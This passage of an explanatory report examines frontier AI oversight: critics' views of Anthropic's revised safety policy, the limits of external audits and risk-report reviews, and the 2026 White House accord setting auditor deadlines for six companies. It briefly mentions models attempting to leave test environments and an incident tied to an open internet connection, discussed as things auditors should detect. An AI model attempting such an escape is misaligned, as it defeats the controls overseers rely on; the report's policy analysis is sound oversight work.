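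Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it won't honor. Using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that each model added little risk even when that wasn't true. They also value the risk reports, particularly for models that only staff can use.

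They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open. A pause would also have warned governments more dramatically than a long report is likely to. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but Anthropic could have been honest and still kept an upper limit on risk. For example, it could have promised to stop above some level of risk whatever its competitors did, even if that level was much higher than the old policy implied. Williams and Freund suggest similar but smaller commitments, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

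### What an outside reviewer can establish

An outside auditor could check whether a company followed its procedure, whether it met its limit, or whether the limit was right, and each check requires different evidence. For the support assistant, the auditor can confirm from dated records that the company set its limit before testing. To confirm that harms are below the limit, the auditor would have to test the filters with new examples and look for harms that customers had not reported. Neither check would show that five harms a month is acceptable. The auditor can say that other companies allow only two, or that the estimates behind the figure are wrong, but someone with the authority to impose risks on customers has to make the final choice.

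The check that Anthropic's policy sets out most clearly is a yearly third-party review of whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. The review could reveal a late report or a missing approval, but it could not reveal that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic plans to have external experts without major conflicts of interest review its risk reports. They would see a report with few or no redactions and could publicly criticise its reasoning and decisions. They could find that a test was too easy or that the evidence doesn't support the stated level of risk. But without a fixed limit on risk, they cannot certify that Anthropic stayed within one.

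Version 3.0 also made this review compulsory only when the model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields and the report has significant redactions. In February 2026, Anthropic said that none of its models required a review yet, although it was running trials. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Version 3.2 partly addresses this objection by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review and requiring the trust to approve the choice of reviewers. The trust is still part of Anthropic's governance, so its independence depends on who its members are and how willing they are to use these powers.

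### Auditors for six companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from getting into other people's systems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu.

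*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on at a meeting with the administration on 3 December.

| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
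| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The order is awkward because the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards to audit against are due. That could be useful if the auditors help make the standards strict, but auditors who help write a standard are badly placed to criticise it later. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

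The auditors' task isn't entirely clear either. Under the accord, they assess whether controls work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire them "to monitor model safety", which could be much broader. If a company's standard requires it to detect a model's attempts to leave a test environment, an auditor could stage such attempts and count how many the company notices. That would test whether the safeguard works, and it might have exposed the kind of open internet connection behind the Muse Spark incident. But each company sets its own minimum standards, so a good audit could still confirm that a company had met a weak limit.

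The companies also choose the auditors. New York's employers had a similar choice, and some paid for bias audits and then withheld the results. The auditors would be more credible if they reported to the board committee, could publish their main findings and could not lose the contract for an unwelcome result.

Government evaluators can face pressure too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that one of their models is unsafe. Government evaluators therefore need some of the same protections as private auditors, including secure funding and the freedom to publish results that their superiors dislike.
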